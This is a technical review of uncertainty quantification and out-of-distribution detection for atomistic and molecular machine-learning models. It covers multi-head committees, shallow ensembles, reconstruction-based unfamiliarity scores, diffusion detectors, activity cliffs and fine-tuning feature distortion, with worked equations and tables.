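A standard way to estimate error is to train several models, called a committee, on different data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Training eight foundation models would be very expensive, so *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (Beck, Simko and colleagues, 2025) attaches eight new heads to the frozen encoder of a single model, MACE. The encoder produces embeddings for each atom, and a head turns them into that atom's share of the energy. The shares add up to the total energy, and the forces follow from how that total changes as the atoms move.

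The encoder and the original head stay frozen. The new heads start from random weights and train on non-overlapping sets of 1,000 structures each. Together they add about 15,000 weights, less than 0.2% of the model.

All 8,000 training structures come from MPtrj, the dataset behind the original model. Beck and colleagues selected them in rounds, each time adding the 100 structures for which the current heads' predictions differed most and then retraining the heads. Heads trained on 8,000 randomly chosen structures were nearly as accurate. Beck and colleagues describe their selection as 5% of MPtrj, which they count as 146,000 structures, but the ion study puts MPtrj at about 1.5 million, which would make the share 0.5%.

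For the force on one atom along one axis, let $F_n$ be the prediction of head $n$, with $N = 8$ heads. The committee's prediction is the mean and its warning is the spread:

$$\bar F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} F_n, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(F_n - \bar F\big)^2}$$

Averaging $\sigma$ over the three axes gives one warning per atom. Here are invented predictions for two atoms, in eV/Å:

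| | Predictions of the eight heads | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom A | 0.50, 0.54, 0.47, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.46, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.024 |
| Atom B | 0.90, 0.20, 0.60, 0.10, 0.80, 0.40, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.274 |

The committee predicts the same force for both atoms, but the warning for B is eleven times as large.

The raw spread is often smaller than the true error. Beck and colleagues correct for this in some of their tests by multiplying every spread by a constant $\alpha$, where $\alpha^2$ is the average of (error/spread)² on a validation set. If $\alpha$ is 2, the two warnings become about 0.05 and 0.55. The correction needs reference calculations, and it cannot change which atoms look riskiest because it multiplies every warning by the same number.

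The mean covers only the eight new heads, not the original one. The spread therefore warns of errors in the new committee's prediction, and Beck and colleagues tested it against those errors. They did not report testing whether it also works for a user who keeps running simulations on the original head. It may well do so, since all nine heads take the same embeddings as input. Correlating the spread with the original head's errors would show whether it does, and the team had already calculated both on the same structures.

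Switching to the committee's mean reduces accuracy somewhat. The original head was slightly better on new structures and clearly better on MPtrj, but the MPtrj comparison unfairly favored it because it had trained on the test structures.

### How well the spread tracks the error

Beck and colleagues first tried the design on models small enough that they could also train eight complete ones from scratch for comparison. On a drug-like molecule, with training structures from a simulation at 300 kelvin and test structures from one at 1,200 kelvin, the force spread across the eight heads tracked the error almost as well as the spread across the eight separate models. They found no atoms with a large force error and a small spread. On liquid water, the eight-headed model had the higher correlation between spread and error when the simulation method changed, but it also had more atoms with large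 errors. Across ten small organic molecules, the separate models had the highest correlation.

For energies, however, the correlation between spread and error on the ten molecules was only 0.37. Eight separate models also gave 0.37, so the shared encoder was not the cause of the weak correlation.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of freezing, because the encoder in the small models trained together with the heads. The tests of the frozen foundation model used 10,000 MPtrj structures left over from the selection and 10,000 from OMat24, a newer collection with many systems that MPtrj lacks. The spread still rose with the force error, but the correlation was moderately lower than in the small models, and some atoms had a large error and a small spread. This was more noticeable on MPtrj, where the selection had already removed the structures with the most disagreement, which probably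 made the test harder.

The OMat24 results also leave out the worst failures. A few extreme errors would have dominated the statistics, so Beck and colleagues removed every force component on which the original model was wrong by more than 5 eV/Å and every energy on which it was wrong by more than 1 eV. This excluded 764 force components and 18 energies, or 0.019% of the data. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring a correlation, but these are the errors that people running simulations most need to be warned about, and the published correlation doesn't show whether the spread would have caught them.

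Training the eight heads took 37 hours on one H100 graphics processor, while training the original model took 2,600 processor-hours on older A100s. The trained model computes all eight energies in a single pass through the network. The mean force takes no more computation than an ordinary force prediction, because the program can average the energies first and differentiate once. Computing the spread of the forces requires a separate backward pass for each head.

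Beck and colleagues also fine-tuned eight complete copies of MACE-MP-0 on the same eight sets of 1,000 structures, keeping total compute equal. The spread of the copies' predictions was still an adequate guide to their error, but that error was about four times the original model's, probably because the updates damaged what the encoder had learned in pretraining. The team expects larger training sets to narrow this gap but require more computation.

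### Shallow ensembles and last-layer formulas

Shallow ensembles are a close relative of the multi-head committee. Matthias Kellner and Michele Ceriotti proposed the version known as DPOSE, which gives a network many outputs in its last layer and trains them all on the same data. The outputs differ because of the loss, the negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln(2\pi\sigma^2)\right]$$

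Here $\Delta$ is the error of the mean and $\sigma$ is the spread. The first term is large when the spread is small relative to the error, and the second grows with the spread. For a given error the loss is lowest when $\sigma = |\Delta|$, so training pushes the spread towards the size of the error. The multi-head committee's loss, by contrast, contains only prediction errors, and its spread is a by-product of differences in data and starting weights.

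Vinchurkar, Abdelmaqsoud and Kitchin (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles*, gave the SchNet model 64 outputs and trained it on small molecules made of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and fluorine. The variance of the outputs (the square of their spread) was 0.09 for CF₄ and rose to 62 when they replaced the fluorine with chlorine, an element absent from the training data. Larger molecules raised the variance much less. It stayed near 0.08 for alkanes of up to eight carbon atoms and was only 0.66 at eighteen, although the training data stopped at nine. The variance can therefore detect some unfamiliar molecules, but the comparison doesn't show that it estimates error, because no errors are listed beside the variances.

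In another experiment, Vinchurkar and colleagues froze all but the last layer, which they trained on metal alloy surfaces. The median variance on non-metal surfaces was about 0.03, while nearly all the alloy values were below 0.01, and the predictions for non-metals were also less accurate. However, the frozen encoder had been pretrained on both kinds of surface, so only the last layer had not been trained on non-metals.

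Before Beck's team, Jenna Bilbrey and colleagues tried retrained output layers on MACE foundation models, mainly for energies. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) say in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* that the resulting ensembles identify some unfamiliar structures but systematically underestimate the errors.

It is also possible to do without new heads altogether. Bigi, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks*, derived a formula that works on any trained network with a linear last layer:

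$$\sigma_\star^2 = \alpha^2\, f_\star^\top \big(F^\top F + \varsigma^2 I\big)^{-1} f_\star$$

In this formula, $f_\star$ is the vector that enters the last layer for the new input, and the rows of the matrix $F$ are the corresponding vectors for the training data. The small constant $\varsigma^2$ keeps the calculation stable, and $\alpha$ is again a scale factor calibrated on a validation set. The estimate is large when the new vector points in a direction that is rare among the training vectors. Suppose there are two features, $F^\top F$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\varsigma$ is negligible. The vector $(1, 0)$ then gets $\sigma = 0.1\alpha$, and the vector $(0, 1)$ gets $\sigma = \alpha$. The Mahalanobis distance used for detection is similar, but it is measured from a class average instead of from zero.

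The formula requires only one preparatory pass through the training data, to compute $F^\top F$. On nine standard regression datasets, Bigi and colleagues found it comparable with established methods, including ensembles of separate networks. But the derivation assumes that the layers before the last one contribute nothing to the uncertainty, so the formula has no term for error that arises when the encoder misrepresents a structure.

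The formula did poorly on forces from a later version of MACE-MP-0. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2026), in *Flexible uncertainty calibration for machine-learned interatomic potentials*, found a rank correlation of 0.386 with the true force error on lithium chloride. They also divided a simulation of a catalyst surface into time windows and checked how often the structure with the highest estimated error in a window also had the highest true error. The formula succeeded in 30.8% of the 40-picosecond windows. With one reference calculation every 20 picoseconds, each of these windows contains about two structures, so a random pick would have succeeded about half the time. The percentages suggest only about 5 to 13 windows of each length, which is too few to conclude that the formula is worse than chance, but the results provide no evidence that it is better.

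The force estimate was also slow to compute, because it needs the derivative of every feature with respect to every atomic position. In timings by Ho and colleagues, it raised the evaluation time from 0.018 to 0.977 seconds, though they note that a better implementation could reduce this. Drawing a small set of last-layer weights from the distribution behind the formula, and using their spread, avoids most of the extra computation.

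### When all the heads are wrong together

The limits of a committee follow from its arithmetic. Write each head's prediction as $F_n = F_{true} + b + d_n$, where $b$ is the error that all the heads share and the individual deviations $d_n$ add up to zero. Then

$$\bar F - F_{true} = b, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d_n^2}.$$

The error of the mean equals $b$, which does not appear in the spread. If the true force on atom A in the earlier example were 1.00 eV/Å, the committee would be wrong by 0.50 eV/Å while its spread was 0.024 eV/Å. The spread is a useful warning only if individual deviations and shared errors tend to grow together.

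This applies to separately trained models too, but a shared encoder adds another way to fail. If two structures have the same embeddings, each head predicts the same energy for both, so the spread across heads is also the same, and adding more heads can't flag one structure without flagging the other.

Beck and colleagues tested the small models on unseen chemistry. They trained on nine of the ten organic molecules and tested on the tenth, leaving out ethanol, paracetamol and uracil in turn. Even after rescaling, the spread was smaller than the true error for most atoms. The worst case was the carbon atoms in uracil's ring. The heads had probably learned similar responses to ring carbons from other molecules in the data, but only uracil has nitrogen in its ring, and the predicted forces were badly wrong. The test shows that heads can make similar errors on new chemistry, but it can't show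 whether freezing the encoder causes this, because the encoder was not frozen. Beck and colleagues expect the same problem in foundation models, though less severely because the training data are more varied.

The best evidence that the encoder can be responsible comes from Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*. They trained small models on five materials and scored the error estimates on a scale based on the negative log-likelihood. A score of 100% means every estimate equals the true error, and 0% means the estimates are no better than giving every prediction the same error bar. A few overconfident predictions are enough to make the score negative. An error of 0.50 with a spread of 0.024, as for atom A, gives a negative log-likelihood of about 206, compared with 0.7 if the spread matched the error.

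The table gives their scores for energy. The models in the middle two columns start with heads drawn using the last-layer formula, and then either the last layer alone or the whole model is trained with the negative log-likelihood.

| Material | Last-layer formula | Last layer retrained | Whole model fine-tuned | Shallow ensemble from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionic liquid | −77.5% | −137.6% | 65.6% | 64.8% |
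| Amorphous carbon | −16.4% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 31.7% |
| Small peptide | −1.5% | −1.0% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Liquid water | 22.5% | 28.6% | 34.9% | 49.8% |
| Barium titanate | 41.5% | 14.8% | 5.4% | 73.8% |

On the ionic liquid, the formula gave low uncertainty to some very low-density structures whose energy errors exceeded 50 meV per atom. Retraining the last layer made the score worse, while fine-tuning the whole model corrected it. Schäfer and colleagues infer from how the retrained models behaved that the frozen encoder had placed these structures too close to ordinary ones for a linear head to separate them. Heads with a hidden layer, such as those in MACE, might still have separated them.

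The other rows show smaller effects. On barium titanate, both kinds of retraining gave worse estimates than the unmodified formula, and fine-tuning the whole model gave the worst. The loss also causes some failures that look like missing information in the frozen features. Models calibrated only on energies were overconfident about the forces on boron and fluorine atoms in the ionic liquid. Retraining just the last layer with a loss that included force errors removed that problem, so the frozen features must have contained the necessary information.

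For users with an existing foundation model, Schäfer and colleagues recommend drawing heads from the last-layer formula and then fine-tuning the whole model. This fine-tuning changes the model's original predictions, which removes the main advantage of a side head.

Ho and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained a small network to correct the formula's estimates. The network takes MACE's embedding of each atom as input and outputs a factor that multiplies the estimate. It is trained on actual force errors from a calibration set. On lithium chloride, it raised the rank correlation from 0.386 to 0.589. After calibration on catalyst surfaces without platinum, it raised the ordinary correlation on platinum-doped surfaces from 0.347 to 0.677. Unlike a committee, such a network can learn that a certain kind of atom tends to have large errors even when the heads' predictions agree. This requires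 the embedding to distinguish that kind of atom from others and the calibration set to include similar atoms. The gains were limited on two broad materials datasets, where errors were less closely tied to local structure.

The hardest test used 2,000 organic molecules, far from the inorganic crystals in MPtrj. The last-layer formula gave most atoms nearly the same uncertainty, whatever their error. The reference forces came from a different quantum-mechanical method than the one behind MACE-MP-0, so part of each measured error came from that difference. This could weaken the correlation between uncertainty and error, but it would not make the uncertainties so similar. The correction network again gave the best results of the methods tested, and about 25 to 50 calibration structures were enough.

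Liu and colleagues combined eleven pretrained models with different designs, so the models do not share an encoder. On OMat24, the rank correlation between the models' disagreement and the true force error was 0.87. A confidence head built into Orb, another foundation model, also reached 0.87, yet some structures with moderate Orb confidence had errors above 10 eV/Å. When Liu and colleagues discarded the least certain structures first, they could keep about 80% of the data with a typical force error below 0.06 eV/Å, compared with about 40% using Orb's head. Part of that difference may come from the accuracy of the models, since each method was judged on its own predictions. The eleven models need no extra training, but a simulation that uses them to monitor error continuously has to run all eleven, and they can still be wrong together where their training data have the same gaps.

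## Training the detector together with the predictor

The encoders behind Mole-PAIR and the MACE committees were fully trained before any reliability warning was added. If such an encoder has discarded the detail that makes a molecule unusual, no head can recover it. The main alternative is to train the model to keep this detail from the start. *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* (2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026, presents a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target and also reconstructs the molecule from its embedding. Poor reconstruction serves as the warning, measured by a score called "unfamiliarity".

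### One encoder, two tasks

A network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it is an autoencoder. The research group's code page, molML's *Molecular Machine Learning*, describes the model as a joint autoencoder and property predictor. In general form, such a model has an encoder $f_\theta$, a property head $g_\phi$ and a decoder with weights $\omega$, which tries to rebuild the molecule. Training adjusts all three:

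$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi,\,\omega} \sum_i \Big[ L\big(g_\phi(f_\theta(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \gamma\, R_{\theta,\omega}(x_i) \Big]$$

$R$ is the reconstruction error, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. In each training step, the encoder turns a batch of molecules into embeddings. The head predicts the property from these embeddings, and the decoder reconstructs the molecules from them. The property error then updates the head, the reconstruction error updates the decoder, and both update the encoder.

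Minimizing the two errors can require the encoder to keep different information. It may need only a few features to separate active from inactive molecules and could discard the rest, but it has to keep the ring system and every side chain to rebuild a molecule. If $\gamma$ is close to zero, the encoder behaves like that of an ordinary classifier and keeps little information for the decoder. If $\gamma$ is very large, the embeddings describe structure well but may be of little use for predicting activity. Reconstruction needs no laboratory measurements, so a joint model can also learn from untested molecules.

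To score a new molecule, the program runs it through the encoder and decoder and compares the result with the original. Suppose the decoder writes SMILES one character at a time. A natural score is then the average surprise at the correct characters:

$$u(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\omega\big(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of characters. If the decoder gives the three characters of ethanol, CCO, probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.13. For CBO, which has boron in place of the second carbon, the probabilities might be 0.90, 0.02 and 0.70. The score is then 1.46, and almost all of it comes from the boron.

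This works only if the network is bad at rebuilding molecules unlike its training data. A powerful decoder may rebuild them well, especially if they are simple. Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) describe this failure as a reconstruction shortcut in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*. The network may also rebuild a molecule of a familiar kind badly because the molecule is intricate. Dividing by $T$ corrects for length, but a plain carbon chain is still easier to rebuild than a set of fused rings with the same number of characters.

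A reconstruction score does not require joint training. A team could freeze an existing encoder and train only the decoder, as a side head. But the frozen embeddings may lack the detail needed to reconstruct even familiar molecules, in which case the score could not distinguish them from unfamiliar ones. Testing both versions on the same molecules would show how much of the benefit comes from training the encoder and how much from using reconstruction as a score.

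### Results on activity data and in the laboratory

*Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* found that, across more than 30 bioactivity datasets, unfamiliarity identified out-of-distribution molecules and reliably predicted how well the classifier performed. Unfamiliarity also gave information that traditional methods missed when applied to large molecular libraries that differed strongly from the training data.

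The traditional measure is structural distance, based for example on the share of fragments that a molecule has in common with its closest training molecule. Reconstruction instead measures how well the decoder can rebuild the molecule. A new arrangement of common fragments can be far from every training molecule and still be easy to rebuild, because the decoder has learned the parts and how they usually connect. A single rare atom may barely change the structural distance but spoil the reconstruction.

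The study also used unfamiliarity to select molecules for laboratory tests against two clinically relevant kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. It found seven compounds that had limited similarity to the training molecules and low micromolar potency, meaning they had an effect at a few millionths of a mole per litre. That is typical of a starting point for drug development, while a finished kinase drug is often hundreds of times more potent.

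The seven compounds show that a model can be right about molecules that look quite different from its training data. The unfamiliarity score's contribution is harder to judge from the number of hits alone, because it depends on how many compounds the chemists had to test and how many hits the classifier would have produced without the score.

### Detectors with their own generative model

A separate generative model can also flag unfamiliar molecules, which leaves the predictor unchanged. In August 2024, Shen and colleagues presented two diffusion-based detectors of this kind. The simpler one adds noise to a molecule, has the diffusion model remove it, and compares embeddings of the original and the reconstruction. On DrugOOD's IC50 data, it reached an AUROC of 0.788 for scaffold shift, 0.685 for size and 0.619 for assay. It was slow because each molecule needed many denoising steps. The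 comparison was also too coarse, because familiar and unfamiliar molecules share pieces such as benzene rings, which makes their embeddings similar.

The improved version does the slow work in advance by generating prototype molecules that are close to the training data and far from artificial outliers. The outliers come from a diffusion model with deliberately disturbed weights. A new molecule's score is its similarity to the nearest prototype, computed directly from atoms and bonds. AUROC on the IC50 data rose to 0.916 for scaffold shift, 0.938 for size shift and 0.837 for assay shift. The assay result is well above Mole-PAIR's 0.660, although the two teams used different samples. But FPR95 for assay shift was 0.647, so nearly two thirds of the unfamiliar molecules would have passed as familiar.

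Shen and colleagues found that the results hardly changed as they varied the number of prototypes from 2 to 16. Two molecules cannot represent the variety of ring systems in a drug collection, so the score probably relies on broad features such as size and composition. Those features would be enough to do well on DrugOOD, where even the scaffold splits partly follow size. Testing with prototypes was much faster than rebuilding every molecule, but slightly slower than GOOD-D, a competing detector that runs a trained graph network on each molecule.

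Graber and colleagues applied diffusion to a harder kind of input, the 3D structure of a small molecule bound to a protein. Their diffusion model defines a fixed path from each complex to pure noise. Following the path gives a log-likelihood, a measure of how typical the complex is of the training data:

$$\log p(x_0) = \log p_1(x_1) + \int_0^1 \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}(x(t),t)\right) dt$$

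Here $x_0$ is the original complex, $x_1$ is the noise at the end of its path, $p_1$ is the known distribution of that noise, and $v$ is the direction of movement along the path. The integral measures how much neighbouring paths spread apart between $x_0$ and $x_1$.

To test the score, the team removed seven protein families from the training data. Six received mostly low likelihoods, as they should. The seventh, the carbonic anhydrases, received higher likelihoods than the training data. These proteins bind unusually small molecules in the dataset, and generative models tend to give simple inputs high likelihoods whether or not they are familiar.

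The team then added 18 measures of the path, such as how far it moves and how abruptly it changes, bringing the total to 19. The final score compares how common a complex's 19 measurements are among familiar examples with how common they are among unfamiliar ones. The table compares the score's AUROC with that of standard anomaly detectors on frozen embeddings from GEMS, a network that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein.

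| Unfamiliar complexes | Diffusion detector | Best detector on frozen GEMS embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| HIV proteases | 0.963 | 0.922 |
| Carbonic anhydrases | 0.951 | 0.728 |
| HSP82 chaperones | 0.939 | 0.659 |
| Urokinase-type activators | 0.888 | 0.928 |
| Serine/threonine kinases | 0.842 | 0.804 |
| Estrogen receptors | 0.754 | 0.721 |
| CASF2016 (a mixed benchmark) | 0.708 | 0.554 |
| Transporter proteins | 0.639 | 0.919 |

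The diffusion detector did better on six of the eight sets, but it had an important advantage. Its diffusion model learns from structures alone, and Graber and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but the final score also requires examples of unfamiliar complexes from the kind of shift under test. The detectors on frozen embeddings learned only from familiar complexes, although the team reported the best of five for each set. The result for carbonic anhydrases is weaker evidence than it looks, because with labelled examples even a detector that used only the likelihood could have learned that unusually high values are suspicious.

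The test of the diffusion detector also took its familiar complexes from the training data. A high AUROC may therefore partly reflect whether the diffusion model was trained on that exact complex, rather than whether the complex is similar to those in the training data. Using the held-out validation complexes as the familiar group would have avoided this.

The diffusion model has 6.4 million weights, and the team trained it for 1,400 passes through 10,510 complexes, or about 920,000 updates. Scoring also takes a lot of computation, because the program runs the network twice at every step along the path and calculates derivatives. With 400 steps, the number the team chose for generating new complexes, scoring one complex would take 800 runs of the network. A distance score on frozen embeddings needs only the embedding, which the predictor computes anyway.

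### How well unfamiliarity predicts error

Graber and colleagues also compared the likelihoods with the errors of GEMS, which they had trained on the same complexes. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the median log-likelihood and the mean absolute error was −0.88, so GEMS tended to do worse on less typical datasets. With only eight datasets, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.46 to −0.98. The comparison also excludes the carbonic anhydrases, on which the likelihood had failed.

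A score can predict a group's accuracy well and still be poor at identifying which individual predictions are wrong. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 familiar molecules and 70 of 100 unfamiliar ones. Flagging the unfamiliar molecules correctly picks out the group with more errors, but 70% of the flagged predictions are right, and 10 of the 40 wrong predictions are not flagged. The flag's AUROC for detecting wrong predictions is only 0.66, counting ties as half.

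The results for individual complexes show the same limitation. Graber and colleagues fitted a band of exponential curves to the relationship between likelihood and error. Of 6,223 complexes outside the training data, 75.8% had errors within the band, 8.8% had larger errors, and 15.4% had smaller ones. The team fitted the curves to a sample of these complexes, so the band might fit new data less well.

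They also divided each error by the variance of the measured binding strengths in its dataset, to allow for differences between datasets. An error of 1 unit then counts as 4 if the variance is 0.25, but as 0.5 if the variance is 2. Part of the apparent link between likelihood and error could therefore come from how much binding strength varies within each dataset.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. Let $\ell(x)$ be the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less typical complexes, with mean $\bar\ell$ and variance at most $\sigma^2$ on familiar data. Assume that the prediction error $e(x)$ never exceeds $c(\ell(x))$, where $c$ is a curve that never falls as $\ell$ increases. Then, for any margin $\alpha > 0$,

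$$P\big(e(x) > c(\bar\ell + \alpha)\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 3\sigma$, at most 11% of familiar complexes can have an error above $c(\bar\ell + 3\sigma)$. The proof is short and correct, but the strength of the guarantee depends mostly on the assumption. If one very typical complex has a huge error, $c$ must be at least that high for every less typical complex, which makes the guarantee almost uninformative. The guarantee also covers only familiar data, where users least need a warning.

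### Activity cliffs and other mismatches

Activity cliffs, where a small structural change has a large effect, cause errors on molecules that look familiar. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) cites a series of studies in which machine learning models were least accurate at these cliffs. The models tend to give similar molecules similar predictions, which is usually sensible but fails at a cliff.

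Suppose a compound blocks an enzyme at 10 nanomolar. Chemists add a methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogens), which bumps into the wall of the enzyme's pocket, and the compound now needs 10,000 nanomolar. A model trained on the first compound may predict nearly the same potency for the second and be wrong by a factor of 1,000. An unfamiliarity score is unlikely to flag this error, because the decoder has rebuilt thousands of methyl groups and so rebuilds this molecule almost perfectly.

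Valence Labs' *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* tests this situation directly. Its benchmark groups molecules by structure and splits them so that the training and test sets have similar structures and similar proportions of cliff compounds. Any errors on cliff compounds must therefore come from something other than unfamiliar structures.

*GraphCliff* (2025) traces part of the problem to the embedding. Its graph network was designed for activity cliffs but still gave some cliff pairs very similar embeddings because the molecules had the same overall structure. On cliff compounds its average error was 0.757, slightly worse than the 0.751 of a much simpler model using ECFP fingerprints, which preserve finer distinctions.

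Reconstruction could help with this, because the encoder must capture the extra methyl group for the decoder to reconstruct it. But the reconstruction error does not reflect the methyl group's effect on potency. *GraphCliff* suggests adding a training loss that pushes the embeddings of cliff pairs apart. This loss requires activity measurements for both molecules in a pair.

Some activity cliffs can be predicted. The model in *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) ranks the positions on a molecule where a small change is likely to have a large effect. Its first choice was right 53% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. Predicting which specific change to make was intractable, so chemists can use the model to find a sensitive position but still need experiments to choose the change.

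A molecule with a familiar structure can also have an unusual property value. *BOOM* (2025) defines out-of-distribution molecules by property value, holding out those with the rarest values in each of ten quantum-chemical datasets. A score based only on structure may miss them, since a molecule can have an extreme value without a strange ring system or a rare atom.

In the opposite mismatch, the molecule is unfamiliar but the prediction is correct. Suppose chemists replace a carbon with silicon in a part of a drug that points away from its target. A decoder trained on molecules without silicon can't rebuild the new molecule, but the drug may bind almost as before, and a predictor that relies on the unchanged part will be right. The seven kinase compounds are a real example of correct predictions despite limited structural similarity. A filter that discarded every structurally distant molecule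 would have removed them, even though discovery teams are often looking for new structures.

The evidence supports using unfamiliarity as a warning that errors are more likely, especially across a whole batch of molecules. It doesn't justify treating every flagged prediction as wrong, and it gives even less reason to assume that every unflagged prediction is right.

### Joint training or a side head

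The main advantage of joint training is that the representation can learn to keep the information needed for detection. Shen and colleagues argue that detection and prediction compete when they share a representation. *Synergistic Benefits of Joint Molecule Generation and Property Prediction*, however, reports that joint training improved Hyformer, a model that both generates molecules and predicts their properties, including on out-of-distribution molecules. But it also describes training joint models as a daunting challenge, and Hyformer needed a special attention mechanism and a joint pretraining scheme. Whether jointly trained tasks help or hinder each other probably depends on the design and on the balance between the losses.

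A team that already has a working predictor has to replace it to train the detector jointly. It then has to recompute its stored embeddings, retrain every head and validate all the predictions again, which a side head on the frozen model would avoid. The team has to repeat this work each time it changes the encoder to improve the detector's warnings.

This matters much less for a new project, because the team has to train and validate a predictor anyway. The team could also train the joint model once and then freeze it, which would give later heads an encoder that had learned to preserve structural detail.

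## Why full fine-tuning can fail on unfamiliar inputs

Changing the encoder can make a predictor less accurate as well as harder to maintain, as Beck and colleagues found when they fine-tuned whole copies of MACE-MP-0. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) first gave what is now the usual explanation for this loss of accuracy in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, and called the effect feature distortion. Until then, researchers had mostly used full fine-tuning for accuracy and linear probing to study what a network had learned.

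Kumar and colleagues trained image classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten unfamiliar ones. In one case the training data were satellite images of North America and the test images came from Africa and Europe. In another, the classifier learned from sketches and then had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. On familiar images, full fine-tuning was right 85.1% of the time on average and linear probing 82.9%. On unfamiliar images the order reversed:

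| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% |
| Entity-30 | New subtypes | 60.7% | 63.2% |
| Living-17 | New subtypes | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% |
| Satellite, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% |
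| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8% | 45.7% |
| Average | | 59.3% | 66.2% |

These figures measure accuracy under shift, meaning how often a classifier picks the right category for an unfamiliar image. Measuring how well it detects that an image is unfamiliar requires separate tests.

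Leaving out DomainNet also shrinks the average gap from 7 points to 5. On DomainNet, linear probing was more accurate even on familiar images (89.4% against 84.5%), possibly because the training set was fairly small, at around 20,000 images. Still, linear probing was more accurate on eight of the ten unfamiliar sets, and the two exceptions are the ones whose makers tried to copy the original dataset closely.

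### The argument and its premises

The theory uses a much simpler model than an image classifier. The encoder is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, the head is a list of $k$ weights $v$, and the prediction is $v^\top Bx$. Kumar and colleagues make four assumptions.

The pretrained features must be good enough that a single head on the pretrained encoder $B_0$ could predict almost correctly for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The training data must cover only some directions of the input space. For example, training inputs might have 10,000 numbers but vary in only 5,000 independent ways. The shift must be large, meaning that unfamiliar inputs also vary in the directions missing from the training data. Finally, the head must start out badly wrong, as it normally does because developers give a new head random or zero weights.

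The damage follows from the gradient. With squared error, and with $r_i = y_i - v^\top B x_i$ for the error on training example $i$,

$$L = \sum_i r_i^2, \qquad \nabla_B L = -2\,v \sum_i r_i\, x_i^\top.$$

Now take a direction $u$ at right angles to every training input, so that $x_i^\top u = 0$ for all $i$. Then

$$(\nabla_B L)\,u = -2\,v \sum_i r_i\,(x_i^\top u) = 0.$$

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's response to the training directions, but its response to $u$ stays exactly as it was after pretraining, however long training lasts. The model uses the same head for both. Training adjusts the head to the changed features, because only those affect the training loss, so the head no longer suits the unchanged ones.

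### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the true answer is their sum, so the correct weights are $w = (1, 1)$. The pretrained encoder produces one feature with weights $(b_1, b_2) = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. These weights already point in the same direction as $w$, so the model needs only a suitable head weight $v$. The only training example is $(1, 0)$, with label 1.

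Linear probing adjusts $v$ until $v \times 0.707 = 1$, which gives $v = 1.414$. At the unfamiliar input $(0, 1)$, the prediction is $1.414 \times 0.707 = 1$, which is correct.

Full fine-tuning starts with a new head, say $v = 0.1$, and changes $v$ and the encoder together. Because the second number of the training input is 0, $b_2$ never moves. If the steps are very small (a limit known as gradient flow), the other two weights follow

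$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2\,b_1(1 - v b_1), \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = 2\,v(1 - v b_1).$$

Multiplying the left equation by $v$ and the right one by $b_1$ gives the same result, so $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate and their difference stays constant:

$$v^2 - b_1^2 = 0.1^2 - 0.707^2 = -0.49.$$

Training ends when $v b_1 = 1$. Together, these two conditions give $v \approx 0.886$ and $b_1 \approx 1.129$. The model fits the training example perfectly, but at $(0, 1)$ it predicts $0.886 \times 0.707 \approx 0.63$ instead of 1. Part of the increase that should have gone into the head went into $b_1$, which doesn't affect predictions in the second direction.

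Stopping early would not help. The prediction at $(0, 1)$ rises steadily from 0.07 to 0.63 and never gets any closer to 1. What matters is where the head starts:

| Starting head weight | Final prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 1.414 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.37 |

All five models fit the training example perfectly, so the training loss gives no hint of which one is right elsewhere.

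### The general theorem

The theorem in Kumar and colleagues extends this to any number of dimensions. At every moment of fine-tuning, the average squared error on unfamiliar data, $L_{ood}$, satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{ood}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

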